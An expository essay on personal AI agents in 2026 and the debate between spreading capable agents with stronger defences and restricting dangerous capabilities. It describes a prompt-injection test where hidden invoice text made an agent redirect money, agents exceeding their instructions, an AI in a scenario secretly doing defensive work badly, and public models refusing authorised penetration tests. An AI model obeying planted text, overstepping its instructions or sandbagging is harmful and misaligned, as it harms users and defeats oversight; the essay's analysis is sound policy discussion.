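# Security, privacy and political institutions as checks on powerful personal AI agents

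## What personal AI agents are and the risks they create

A personal AI agent is an AI system that acts for one person through that person's accounts, apps and money, often without asking at each step. It can read its user's mail, look for a gap in the calendar, fill in a form on a website and pay for what it orders. The agent that drew the most attention in January 2026 began as a programmer's weekend project. By December, Meta, Google and OpenAI were all offering agents to the general public, and people with no technical training had help that used to require staff. The same abilities create risks for users, for people who never chose to use an agent, and for the shops, offices and courts that must handle what agents send them.

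### Agents, chatbots and company systems

An agent is built on a large language model, the same kind of program that produces a chatbot's answers, but the software around the model is different. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study funded by the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts with the tools it has, observes the outcome, and starts again. They do not count a system without this loop as an agent. A program they call the harness turns the model's output into actions (a click, a search, a sent message) and turns the results back into input for the model.

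A plain chatbot only gives answers, so the user can ignore a wrong one, whereas an agent that misreads a date may already have bought the ticket. Shivam, in *Meta Muse and Gemini Spark*, also distinguishes agents from older voice assistants, which could act but mostly relied on predefined commands. The line between chatbots and agents has blurred, though. ChatGPT started as a chatbot, and one version of it can now carry out multi-step tasks in a browser.

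Companies also run agents, for billing questions or IT support, but the company sets their limits. OpenAI writes that each agent it sets up for a business starts with a specific job and receives only the knowledge and system access that the job requires. The company then decides what the agent may do, when it needs approval and when a person should take over. A personal agent has no single job, and its user, who has no IT department, grants its permissions, which are rights to read certain data or take certain actions. For example, Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the launch announcement for the company's agent, says that people choose whether Muse can only read their email or also send it. A user can make that choice on a phone in a few seconds, while a security team makes such decisions for a company's agent.

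### One trip, from inbox to payment

A user in London might ask an agent to arrange a trip to a meeting in Manchester next week for under £200. This example is invented, but the steps follow Meta's and Google's descriptions of what their agents do.

The agent first searches the inbox for the meeting. It might find an invitation with a time and address, and a later message that moves the start by an hour. It then has to decide which start time is correct. The search requires permission to read mail, and that permission covers the whole inbox, including messages from strangers.

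The agent then checks the calendar and sees a dentist's appointment late on the same afternoon. It has to decide whether to book an early train back or propose a new time for the appointment, and the user has not said which to do. Memory may help, since Muse stores details that a person mentions once and uses them later, but the agent cannot tell from a stored preference for cheap tickets how much the appointment matters.

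The agent then opens a browser. Muse runs the browser on a virtual machine, a separate computer in Meta's data centres, and a second program, Sentinel, checks what leaves that machine. The agent reads pages written by people who want to sell something, compares trains and perhaps a hotel, and chooses a combination of price and time.

If the agent has to tell the host when the user will arrive, it drafts an email and stops before sending it. Muse and Google's Gemini Spark both ask for approval before certain actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Panamericana's *¿Qué se sabe de Muse?* describes a test by a user who connected Muse to her Google apps. Muse emailed to arrange a trip to Cape May, New Jersey, and when the reply came, it sorted the restaurant tips into a document and added similar ones. It also recommended two places that had been closed for years.

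In the last step, Muse can pay through Link, a service from the payment company Stripe that creates a single-use card number, so the shop never receives the real one. According to Meta's own description of the design, Muse uses stored passwords and payment details without being able to see them. However, in the Cape May user's test, Amazon blocked Muse's direct access to its store, and at Target she had to type in her details by hand because the site restricted automated clicks at checkout.

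The user in London has made one request and given two approvals. The agent made every decision in between, including which email to trust, which appointment could be moved and which sites to read. The approval request at the end shows a price and a train time, but not why the agent passed over a cheaper train.

### The products at the end of 2026

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published the first of these agents, OpenClaw, in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It runs on the user's own machine, takes instructions through WhatsApp, Telegram or Discord, and can change files, run commands and browse the web. According to *OpenClaw dépasse React sur GitHub avec 250 000 étoiles en 4 mois*, it gained 149,000 stars, which are bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub, in the last week of January 2026. That week, the project also changed its name after a complaint from Anthropic, the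 maker of the Claude models, and 1.49 million database records were left exposed. Cochran (2026) called OpenClaw the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history in *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, a post on GitHub's own blog.

Stars are a poor measure of use because anyone can buy them and agents can generate them. Some users also claimed that OpenClaw starred its own page when they installed it, though others disputed this. A firmer figure comes from China Innovation Watch's *OpenClaw's China frenzy* (2026), which reports that the Chinese cloud provider Tencent had passed 100,000 OpenClaw users by early March. By then China's industry ministry had issued a security advisory, as researchers counted more than 40,000 exposed installations worldwide.

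OpenClaw is a harness without its own model, so the user connects one. That model may be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and modify it. Meta used to release its Llama models this way, but *Life After Llama* describes its turn to a closed model with Muse Spark, the model behind Muse. The company that hosts a closed model can refuse a request or close an account, but no company can switch off an agent that someone runs on their own computer with an open-weight model and a harness like OpenClaw.

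Muse has the best public usage figures. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described it as more proactive and longer-running than typical chatbots. Exame's *Muse, IA da Meta, supera 10 milhões de downloads nos EUA* (2026) reports that the market-research firm Sensor Tower estimated 10.9 million downloads in the first 40 days, 10.2 million of them American, and 2.5 million daily users on 16 October. The daily figure is close to Meta's own. According to the investment newsletter Banyan Hill's *Meta's AI Success Comes With a Catch*, Mark Zuckerberg said on the company's 21 October earnings call that about a quarter of Muse's 10 million users were active on a typical day.

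It is harder to tell how much of this demand will last. Sensor Tower found that 30% of American users were still using Muse after seven days, compared with 19% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok together. But Meta spent an estimated 39% of its October advertising budget on Muse, as reported in Infobae's *Muse, app de IA de Meta, superó los 10 millones de descargas* (2026), and it could promote the app to the 3.6 billion people who use its other services every day. Zuckerberg gave the computing power Muse needs as one reason Meta had not launched it worldwide. Meta launched it in the United Kingdom in late November, with partners including the rail-ticket seller Trainline and the airline easyJet, according to RTTNews' *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent Muse In UK* (2026).

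Google presented Gemini Spark in May. It runs around the clock in Google's cloud and works inside Gmail, Docs and the company's other office tools, as Expansión's *Gemini Spark, el empleado digital* reported at the time. By October the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). That total includes people who only ask the app questions, so it doesn't show how many give tasks to Spark.

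OpenAI announced its agents, called dots, on 29 September. The Indian Express's *OpenAI's Dots explained* describes them as working on their own cloud computers with connections to more than 4,000 apps. When a dot has no task, it does research in the background through the user's connected apps, and in that mode it can read but cannot send messages or change anything. *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI extended dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Downloads, daily users, stars and subscription tiers measure different things, so they can't be meaningfully added up, but Muse alone is enough to show that millions of people use an agent daily.

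### Four routes to harm

An agent can harm its user by simply failing, as with the closed restaurants. It can also be turned against its user by prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page, message or file that an agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. CNA's *What's an AI agent and should you let it pay your bills?* reports a test by Cloudsine, a security firm in Singapore. Its researchers built a simulated bank and gave an agent an invoice to process, with instructions hidden in white text that a human reader would not see. The agent followed them and redirected the money. The result is more worrying because the researchers had not considered the system especially vulnerable to this kind of attack. However, the test was a simulation and does not show how often real payments are misdirected.

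An agent can also harm other people by doing exactly what its user asks. Meta advertises that Muse can negotiate, lower a bill or sell a car for more, and the other party may get a worse deal, as in ordinary commerce. But a user with a grudge could tell an agent to gather everything public about a former partner and write to her employer every week, in a new style each time. This once took enough effort to deter most people, and now it takes one instruction. A company that hosts the agent can refuse if it notices, but the user of an open-weight model may be able to remove the refusals.

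Some harms are not caused by any single user. Reid and colleagues use the term "open environments" for settings where agents meet on public infrastructure without a central authority, and they describe failures there as occurring at the scale of whole populations. In early 2026, an observer of OpenClaw's code page counted six new proposals to change the code in ten minutes, which suggested that much of the activity was automated. Even if each proposal is reasonable, there can be more than the reviewers can read. A public office that must answer every letter is more exposed to this problem than a software project, because it cannot stop accepting letters. Reid and colleagues wrote for organisations that deploy agents and did not directly analyse dealings between consumers' agents, so their framework is only a partial guide to what millions of personal agents will do.

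Finally, an agent may act beyond anyone's instructions. An agent that cannot keep the Manchester trip under £200 might cancel a hotel that the user had booked for another week and count the refund towards the budget. Neither the user nor any planted text would have told it to do so. An approval prompt would catch this only if the agent's designers had required approval for cancellations. Reid and colleagues warn that groups of agents may also acquire collective capabilities that nobody authorised. The cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz told CBS News, for *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, that he would love such help but does not trust the agents now on sale with his email or bank details, partly because they might "go beyond the scope of what they are told to do".

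### Why more access means more risk

Each permission that makes a personal agent more useful also adds risk. An agent with access to email can find the details of a meeting, but it can also read messages from strangers. An agent that can make payments saves the user time at checkout, but hidden instructions in something it reads could cause it to send money to a thief. An agent that keeps working after the user closes the app can respond to a cancelled train at midnight, when nobody is watching it. According to SiliconANGLE, the accounts Muse needs to do its work include email, calendar, financial, health and smart-home apps.

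Official advice has the same problem. In November 2026, three Singapore government agencies recommended that people keep agents away from sensitive accounts, such as those for banking, government services and healthcare. This is sound advice for avoiding loss, but it rules out much of what people would most like to delegate, including time-consuming chores like paying bills and dealing with a tax office.

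Approval prompts are the industry's main compromise, but each one returns some of the work to the user. If there are too many, people will probably stop reading them, and if there are too few, the agent takes important actions on its own. Shivam notes that deciding which actions should need approval remains a challenge. A prompt also protects only the person who sees it, so it does nothing for the former partner in the example above, whose harasser would approve every message.

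### Five responses

There are five main views on what society should do about personal AI agents. One is to make capable agents available to as many people as possible and invest in resilience, which is society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm done with AI. People more worried about the worst cases would restrict the most dangerous capabilities through staged access, in which vetted users get a new capability first and everyone else gets it later or never. Privacy advocates want loyal agents, which are built, and where possible legally bound, to put the user's interests above the provider's. Another proposal is to give agents identifiers, which are credentials that link each agent to a responsible person or organisation, so that anyone harmed can find out who is answerable. Others want political institutions to adopt adaptive regulation, meaning rules with built-in measurement,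 review and revision, because a product that reaches ten million downloads in forty days can change faster than a legislature can amend a law.

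## The case for spreading capable agents and strengthening defences

Companies that sell personal agents have a commercial reason to want everyone to have one, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives his company's version of the case in *Our principles* (2026). Several people who distrust those companies have come to a similar view. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, has argued for what he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc, since his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine start from a worry about political power in *The Intelligence Curse*. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical about AI itself, and reach their position in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

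They disagree about how powerful AI will become, and each leans on a different step, but the reasoning has a common shape:

1. A few companies or governments with sole control of powerful AI would be more dangerous than many people with access to it.
2. Dangerous capabilities spread anyway, whatever a government or company tries to hold back.
3. People can build defences that keep the resulting harm within bounds.
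4. Society should therefore put its money and effort into those defences and let people have the technology.

### Why they fear concentration more

Altman writes that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, or people will hold that power in a decentralised way, which he thinks is much better. He sets out five principles. Democratization means decentralising power in this way and not leaving the key decisions to AI laboratories alone. Empowerment means giving users as much latitude as OpenAI reasonably can, with more caution where the effects are uncertain. Universal prosperity depends on cheap computing power and perhaps on new economic models. Resilience means that companies, governments and others prepare for the new risks together. Under adaptability, he acknowledges that he can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to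 "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

He later turned this into a product goal with the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) want to give everyone on Earth a personal artificial general intelligence (AGI). They compare AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies added seatbelts, traffic laws, crash tests and driving licences. The comparison supports their case less than they suggest, because driving licences keep untested people off the road, which is a restriction on access as well as a source of resilience.

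States and companies invest in people partly because they need their work. Drago and Laine worry that this incentive will weaken once AI does the work, much as a government that lives on oil revenue can neglect its citizens. They fear that a disaster caused with AI would speed this up, because governments take new powers in a crisis and seldom hand them back. One plan they object to, described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, would have everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones while officers watch for suspicious behaviour. A society with good defences would have less reason to adopt such measures.

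Drago and Laine would still rather developers build tools that leave planning and judgement to a person, and they would ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. The agents they do favour are closely fitted to one user, who earns the income and whose taste and judgement the agent depends on.

Buterin's 2023 essay treated AI as a technology that deserves unique care. But he objected to plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power", as quoted by the crypto news site Unchained. A recent example was OpenAI's board, which had just dismissed Altman and then failed to keep him out. *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now* (Roberts, 2023) quotes his complaint that five unaccountable people had made key decisions on secret information.

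Buterin (2025), *My response to AI 2027*, criticises *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which an AI with its own goals kills almost everyone in 2030. He objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He thinks defence is hopeless mainly when one actor gets far ahead of the rest, so spreading technology is part of safety. He still wants superintelligence to arrive later, perhaps through a treaty on the most advanced computing hardware. The abstract of an interview a year earlier, Wiblin and Harris (2024), *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, describes him as rejecting any slowdown, so either he changed his mind or the abstract simplifies his view.

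### Why restriction may not hold

Narayanan and Kapoor use the arms-control term nonproliferation for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers, export controls on hardware and bans on open-weight models. They point out that many organisations publish their code, data and training methods, and that training costs keep falling. Criminals can also ignore licensing rules. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Enforcing nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and they say open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

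Supporters of spreading capable agents also think restriction makes matters worse when it fails. If many products depend on the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, as happened with the worms that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If someone leaks a model's weights, a society that relied on keeping them secret has no other defence.

Their best historical evidence comes from computer security. Fuzzers, which feed a program strange input until something breaks, have for years found flaws at a scale no human can match, and anyone can download one. Defenders gained from them because they had deeper access to their own systems. The US government tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some, but courts and later executive action undid those limits. Encryption now protects online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that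 such transitions are painful. In the early days of internet attacks, for example, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

The weak point in this argument is that a few months of restriction may be enough time to repair a known flaw in a hospital's software, even though it is little use as a permanent barrier. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders that time. So they argue that a society shouldn't rely on restriction, but they don't claim that it is useless.

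### Four kinds of defence

Most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, would be useful however AI develops. They are more cautious about encouraging open models and spreading oversight among competing regulators, because both could make a superintelligence harder to control.

One concrete measure for biological defence is to put short-wave ultraviolet (UV-C) lamps in ventilation systems, where they kill germs in the passing air. Drago and Laine compare this to the filtration and chlorination of water, which ended epidemics of typhoid and cholera. Buterin roughly estimates the effect of a larger set of measures. Better air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant testing that lets infected people know to stay at home by a factor of 3, and a mild boost to the immune system by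 a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18.

By textbook estimates, one measles patient infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. An 18-fold cut in transmission would reduce that to about one new case or fewer, enough to stop an outbreak from growing. But these factors are illustrations, not measurements, and they assume that nearly everyone takes part. At the low end of Buterin's range, a tenfold cut, measles would still spread. Building owners would have to buy the lamps unless a government did. Drago and Laine want governments to fund such technology on the model of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that backed Covid vaccines.

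In cybersecurity, the proposed defence is to use AI to find flaws in software before it goes on sale. Developers already run automatic tests when code changes, and Buterin expects bug-finding agents to join those tests, so that developers find the holes before attackers see the program. He admits he is more optimistic than most security experts. Old code is harder to secure, especially where it runs physical infrastructure and nobody on the staff understands it well. Drago and Laine propose using AI to rewrite such programs from scratch, which they call the Great Refactor. Unlike a software company checking its own product, a small water utility probably can't afford this work.

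Buterin wants AI that runs on a person's own device, is loyal to that person and protects them from scams and manipulation. His example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the phone itself and checks links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. A personal agent with access to the inbox could do the same job, unless the scammer's message manipulates the agent first. Buterin thinks there is a natural market for protection against scams, so users could pay some of the cost. He doubts that everyone will adopt such tools quickly and would settle at first for getting them to politicians, civil servants and programmers.

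Physical defence is the least developed part of the case. Wiblin and Harris list better fortifications and the satellite internet service Starlink among Buterin's examples. Starlink's terminals connect directly to satellites, so a town can stay online after someone cuts its cables, and customers pay for the service. But one company, SpaceX, owns the network, so Starlink is an awkward example for people who fear concentrated power. Drago and Laine think cheap lethal drones might make physical security more important, but they don't name a remedy.

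### What the money has bought

OpenAI has announced the largest sums. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has a 26% stake in it worth around $130 billion, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). In October 2025 the foundation pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience but gave no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

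In March 2026, OpenAI said that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across life sciences, jobs, community programmes and resilience. That is less than 1% of the value of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI, but far more than the $7.6 million the nonprofit gave away in 2024. The resilience programme, led by OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, includes model safety, protections for young users and preparation for biological threats. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million in October for 163 community, arts and journalism organisations, which may do good but won't protect against pathogens or hackers.

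The company made a separate offer in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes subsidised access to OpenAI's security tools, along with training and technical support. The first recipients are to be American water utilities, grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits. This directly addresses the problem of the utility that can't pay. However, part of the billion is a discount on OpenAI's own products, so it isn't equivalent to a cash grant of that size, and there were no results to report when the offer was announced. The offer also came after a July test in which an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

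Buterin spends his own money on a smaller scale. According to TodayOnChain, in early 2026 he set aside 16,384 ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $45 million, for open-source projects ranging from secure hardware to biotechnology. By 26 February he had sold slightly more ether than that for about $35 million, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin ETH sales hit $35 million, exceeding planned 16,384 ETH allocation* (2026). His Balvi fund also supported PVX-001, PopVax's open-source Covid vaccine. In March it was heading for clinical trials in Australia, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Backs PopVax's Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* (2026). The vaccine is the closest of these projects to a finished defence, but its ability to protect people still has to be tested in trials.

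He has also become warier of political campaigns. In 2021 he gave SHIB cryptocurrency to two organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. He expected them to raise $10 to $25 million, but they raised roughly $500 million. Particle News' *Vitalik Buterin Clarifies SHIB-Funded Donation* reports that he has since distanced himself from the institute's turn to advocacy and favours work on secure hardware, early pandemic detection and air filtration.

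The US government has done less to strengthen defences than this argument requires. Kapoor and Narayanan had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers. In June, OpenAI (2026) asked Congress to launch a government-wide resilience plan.

### Harms that nobody can undo

Resilience includes recovery, but deaths from an engineered epidemic can't be reversed the way a bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) replies to Buterin's essay. In the online discussion of that reply, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why, if defensive AI stays ahead of harmful AI, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis before the first cases appeared.

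Buterin wants society to do more to protect potential victims, or "armor the sheep", and less to hunt down attackers. Kokotajlo agrees that protection is better where there is a choice, but he notes that society deals with murder by catching murderers because it could not put everyone in body armour.

In response to the worst case, Buterin argues that defences need not defeat every attack, because a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. The same risk might also deter a state, but it would do little to deter a person with nothing to lose.

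Kapoor and Narayanan have a better answer for biology. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous substances, whether or not the attacker used AI. DNA suppliers now screen orders voluntarily, and Drago and Laine want governments to require more of them. This is also a restriction, but it applies to laboratory suppliers rather than AI models.

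Kokotajlo also asks who would build the defences. In his scenario, the best defensive tools would have to come from the same AIs that people need protection from, and those AIs could secretly do the work badly. Tom Davidson, another participant, suggested that a company's staff could check for this by asking the AI for its fifty most promising defensive projects and asking human experts for their own fifty. If a great idea were missing from the AI's list, that would be grounds for suspicion. Kokotajlo answered that outsiders could test OpenAI's conduct in this way today and would find many of their best ideas missing, but would not convince enough people that anything was wrong. Both sides agree that defences have a better chance if AI advances more slowly.

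That dispute is about superintelligence, whereas irreparable harm from today's personal agents usually falls on one person. A society can keep working despite many harassment campaigns, but that does not help a woman whose employer receives a hostile letter every week.

### Defences that few will buy

A shop owner who installs ultraviolet lamps pays the whole bill, but much of the benefit goes to customers and the people they would have infected. Economists call something a public good if it benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and markets supply too little of these goods. A scam checker is easier to sell because it protects the buyer.

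Kapoor and Narayanan see a similar problem in government. Resilience requires legislators to find money, agencies to cooperate and warnings to reach thousands of local bodies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order. They conclude that the United States must get better at ordinary policymaking. This admission weakens their case, because if the government can't do that work, their policy may lead to wide release without strong defences. Muse reached millions of people within weeks, and nobody will rewrite the software of America's water utilities that fast. Kapoor and Narayanan would answer that restriction does not pay for defences either, and that if restrictions fail, the damage will be greater where no defences exist.

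The argument for defence does not depend on the view that AI is an ordinary technology. In *AI is not normal technology*, a critic rejects that view but thinks the policy conclusions drawn from it may be correct, because slowing one's own defences is especially dangerous if AI is exceptional. The critic also wants the United States and the West to keep control of the technology's direction. Buterin would reject this goal because he considers a race to beat China a source of risk.

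### The seller's interest

OpenAI gains when more people use its agents, and its Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in the company. The budget for defence therefore tends to grow with the business that makes defence necessary. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said in a WTOP News article that people focus on whether the money goes to charity, but he thought it equally important to ask whether the product itself serves humanity.

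An interested party can still be right, and the other advocates have different interests. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. Drago and Laine want cheap open-source models to hold down the laboratories' prices. They also want people to have "owned rather than borrowed power". One of OpenAI's dots seems unlikely to meet that standard, since OpenAI can change the rules or raise the price. An open-weight model on the user's own machine comes closer, but its misuse is also harder to prevent.

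Altman's admission that empowerment may have to give way has the same problem. He promises that OpenAI will be open about when, how and why its principles change, but he names no level of danger at which access should shrink. Altman and Pachocki would like an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown at the frontier. Until one exists, much of the judgement about when distribution has gone too far is left to OpenAI, which profits from distribution.

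## The case for holding back the most dangerous capabilities

People who favour restriction try to specify when access should be reduced, a question Altman leaves open. They do not object to an agent that books trains, but they think a few abilities are so destructive that society could not recover if everyone's agent had them.

### The urn of inventions

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial, grey balls do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball through luck rather than care, and that a technology cannot be un-invented.

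His main example is a world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery, without enriched uranium. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept this secret for long, because other scientists would have worked it out. Governments could have seized batteries, but not every piece of broken glass. Even if only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a country of 60 million would have 60 such people.

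Bostrom weighs how easy an attack is against how much it destroys. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, civilisation would probably end within a few years.

His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

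- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade.

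Bostrom concludes that preventing mass destruction with easily made weapons would take surveillance good enough to catch attackers while they prepare. It would also take some form of global governance, since one country that refused to watch its citizens could shelter an attacker. He reaches this drastic conclusion by ruling out the alternatives. He argues that stopping all invention would itself be a catastrophe. Halving the number of people who want mass destruction might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because some weapons would need only one willing user. Censorship buys time at best, and the threat of punishment does not deter people who expect to die. Governments would need years to set up the surveillance and global governance, and Bostrom warns that a newly published discovery might leave them hours or days.

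Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also accepts that such surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion. His argument therefore gives a reason for these surveillance powers but doesn't show that it outweighs the danger. He also supports narrower measures that buy time, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order rather than letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. Most current proposals for AI are closer to these measures than to global surveillance.

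### Ability and motive

Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) applies a similar worry to AI. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, observes that mass killing requires a motive and the ability, and that few people have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose. There have been exceptions, such as the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas in Tokyo in 1995. But the cult did not use a contagious disease, which Amodei says was beyond its abilities.

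He fears that AI will give people who already have a motive to do harm the ability to do it. He imagines a model that guides a person of average skill through weeks or months of work and helps whenever a step goes wrong, as technical support does with a broken computer. A personal agent is well suited to this because it remembers earlier steps and keeps working on a task.

Amodei responds to the objection that the information is already online by saying that search engines never supplied certain key steps or the practical know-how. Others object that models offer only theory, but Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. This is the company's own estimate, and no one has observed the effect in real attacks. DNA suppliers could refuse dangerous orders, but Amodei cites a Massachusetts Institute of Technology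 study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He wants mandatory screening of DNA orders as well as limits on AI.

The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that few people may want to carry out a biological attack. Such an attack takes patience, may infect the attacker and cannot easily single out chosen victims. He thinks an attack is unlikely to happen as soon as it becomes possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one over several years and millions of users. Nobody has good data on how many people would try, so much of the disagreement over restriction depends on guesses about that number.

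Anthropic trains its Claude models to refuse help with biological weapons. It also runs a classifier, a separate program that blocks dangerous answers when a user has tricked the model into giving them. For some models, the classifier accounts for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. Competitors could save that money by not running one, so Amodei wants legislation, starting with transparency rules and adding narrow limits as the evidence gets stronger. He also supports air purification and faster vaccines, but he expects less from them than Buterin does, because a pathogen spreads by itself while a vaccination campaign has to reach huge numbers of people quickly.

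### How much a head start is worth

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, shares the fear of catastrophic misuse but rejects permanent restriction. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) argues from two trends. The best model costs more to train each year, while the cost of matching any given model falls quickly. Regulators can keep track of the few data centres able to train the best model, but a rule against a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover ever cheaper machines. Toner says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can run on a gaming chip a couple of years later.

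She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner would instead use the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability, to prepare defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged such preparation as a complement to limits on the technology. Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread of a capability for a limited time, and defenders can use better forecasts to learn earlier what to prepare for.

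Whether the buffer is long enough depends on when defenders gain access and how long they need to find flaws and install fixes. The numbers below are invented. Month 0 is when the first developer's model gains the ability.

| Invented case | Defenders get access | Time to find flaws | Time to install repairs | Defenders finish | Anyone can get it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | Month 1 | 3 months | 4 months | Month 8 | Month 10 | 2 months to spare |
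| Hospital equipment | Month 1 | 3 months | 12 months | Month 16 | Month 10 | 6 months of exposure |
| Hospital equipment, longer buffer | Month 1 | 3 months | 9 months | Month 13 | Month 14 | 1 month to spare |

The hospital installs repairs slowly because it can rarely switch its machines off. In the last case, an early forecast saves the hospital three months by letting it plan shutdowns in advance, and developers delay the capability's spread by four months, though neither measure is enough alone.

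The calculation gets worse if dangers arrive in quick succession. Suppose a new capability appears every four months, spreads ten months later, and takes the same team seven months to deal with. If the team starts in month 1, it finishes the first job two months early, the second one month late and the third four months late, and it falls three months further behind with each job after that. Toner makes the same point when she says she doesn't like our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. She also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer.

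### Staged access in 2026

In 2026 the leading laboratories tried to give defenders such a head start in cybersecurity. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) had called this "differential access" and noted that developers' existing safeguards focused mostly on stopping misuse and less on getting the tools to defenders.

In April, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. For defensive work, it gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. The maintainers had repaired this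 flaw by the time of the announcement, but many others were still unrepaired, so Anthropic withheld their details until fixes were in place.

OpenAI gave more people access to its cyber tools. In February it began checking the identities of individual security workers automatically, and Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that it was adding tiers with stricter checks. Users in the highest tier received GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer sensitive requests.

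By late November, OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, had two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software. OpenAI requires an individual applicant to:

1. be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan;
2. register two secure sign-in methods, one of them a physical security key;
3. save recovery keys and sign in again;
4. verify their identity;
5. choose a security key to use for Daybreak.

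Even then, OpenAI may refuse. Daybreak Red, which is for authorised attacks that test a system's security, accepts only organisations, and GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access. Individuals can apply for Defense Access with a government photo ID, though they may also need a live selfie, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access, for testers who attack systems with permission, admits organisations with up to 75 users each and requires background checks. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users per organisation, and Anthropic reviews applications with the US government. All three tiers prohibit extortion, election interference and physical damage, among other things.

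Ordinary users keep most of the useful functions. Anthropic's public models can review code, repair known flaws and sort security alerts, but they may refuse to confirm that a flaw is exploitable or to help with a penetration test that the system's owner has authorised.
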